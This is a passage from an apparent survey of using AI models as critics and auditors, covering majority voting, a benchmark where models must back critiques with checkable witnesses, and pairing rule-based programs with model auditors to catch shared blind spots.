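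How often critics miss the same flaws varies with the task. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), all five models found nothing in 19 of 150 code samples. In Mahmud's test of circuit designs, there was only one module that all twelve reviewers got wrong, because its specification didn't match the reference design. But a majority vote of three models from different providers was right on 97.4% of Mahmud's modules, the same as the best single model. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a combination of code reviewers also only tied the strongest one, at 73.5%. Voting discards a correct objection that only one critic raises, so reading every report might still help.

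### Critiques with a witness

Requiring evidence for each complaint can make a pool of critics less tiring to deal with. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test around this idea for a future in which people can no longer check whole answers by leading models. Eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and attacked the answers. Every attack had to include a witness, which is evidence of an error that someone can check within a fixed budget by reading only part of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a claimed lemma and a failing test.

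A critic can make three types of claim:

- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question itself is defective, for example because it has two readings with different answers.
- **Obscurity:** the answer leaves out or fails to define something that a reader needs in order to check it.

Each question then goes through these steps:

1. The model that wrote the question answers it, and the other models attack that answer. A single upheld critique removes the question.
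2. Another model answers the question. The question's author either accepts this answer or attacks it.
3. After an attack, the two models can debate the claim for up to five turns each.
4. The remaining models vote on whether to uphold the critique. A unanimous verdict stands.
5. If the models disagree, a person with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science decides.

The question authors accepted 1,201 answers and criticized 618. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of the critiques (92%), rejected 10 and sent 44 to people, although these counts add up to 620 rather than 618. The final tally of wins implies that 593 of the 618 critiques (96%) were upheld.

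This is much higher precision than maintainers reported for Sashiko's comments on kernel patches, but the conditions were easier. Many of the answers came from weak models such as GPT-3.5 and were obviously wrong. A critique counted as upheld even if only one of its complaints was valid. People saw only the cases where the models disagreed, so they would have missed any error that every judge shared.

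The share of critiques upheld doesn't show how many errors the critics missed. As a partial check, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, because when two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), and in at most 0.4% of pairs written by two leading models. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this check can't find shared errors, which matter most for a panel of similar critics.

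More encouragingly, judging a witness took much less skill than solving the problem. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques. A witness for the door model's missing key requirement could be a one-step plan in which a person with no key unlocks the door. Someone could compare that plan with the real door without reading any other rule. The drawback is that a critic has to drop a correct suspicion if it can't produce such a plan.

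### Another model or another kind of check

A witness screens out false alarms but doesn't reveal flaws that every critic misses. Ordinary software works differently from a language model, so it may miss different flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested this on 140 datasets and similar items with deliberately inserted flaws. A program that checked the data against its documentation caught 92, a model auditor caught 65, and the two together caught 112.

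They missed 28 of the same items, and would have shared about 26 misses if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.07, compared with 0.39 and 0.56 for the panels of judges. The program also flagged no clean data, so including it added no false alarms.

| What was added | Flawed items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More readings, across three families of auditor (Python programs) | 30.0% → 48.2% | 16.0% → 36.0% |
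| A rule-based program beside one model auditor (data) | 46% → 80% | 2.9% → 2.9% |

The tasks differ, and a rule-based program may be especially good at finding faults inserted in data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Mei and Douglas's numerical and contradiction checks on Lean statements also caught errors that every model reviewer had missed.

Mechanical evidence adds little when the model already finds the same faults. Che and colleagues used proof-checker evidence to overrule a model judge on 1,487 Lean statements. The proof checker refuted 47 of the statements or found them contradictory, and the judge's verdict already matched the evidence on 40 of those. The evidence changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better, and recall rose only from 87.2% to 87.8%.

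Software can also miss a class of errors that a model catches. In another experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a program traced every number in a scientific report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Similarly, a description and a formal world model that both leave out the door's key would agree with each other despite the error.
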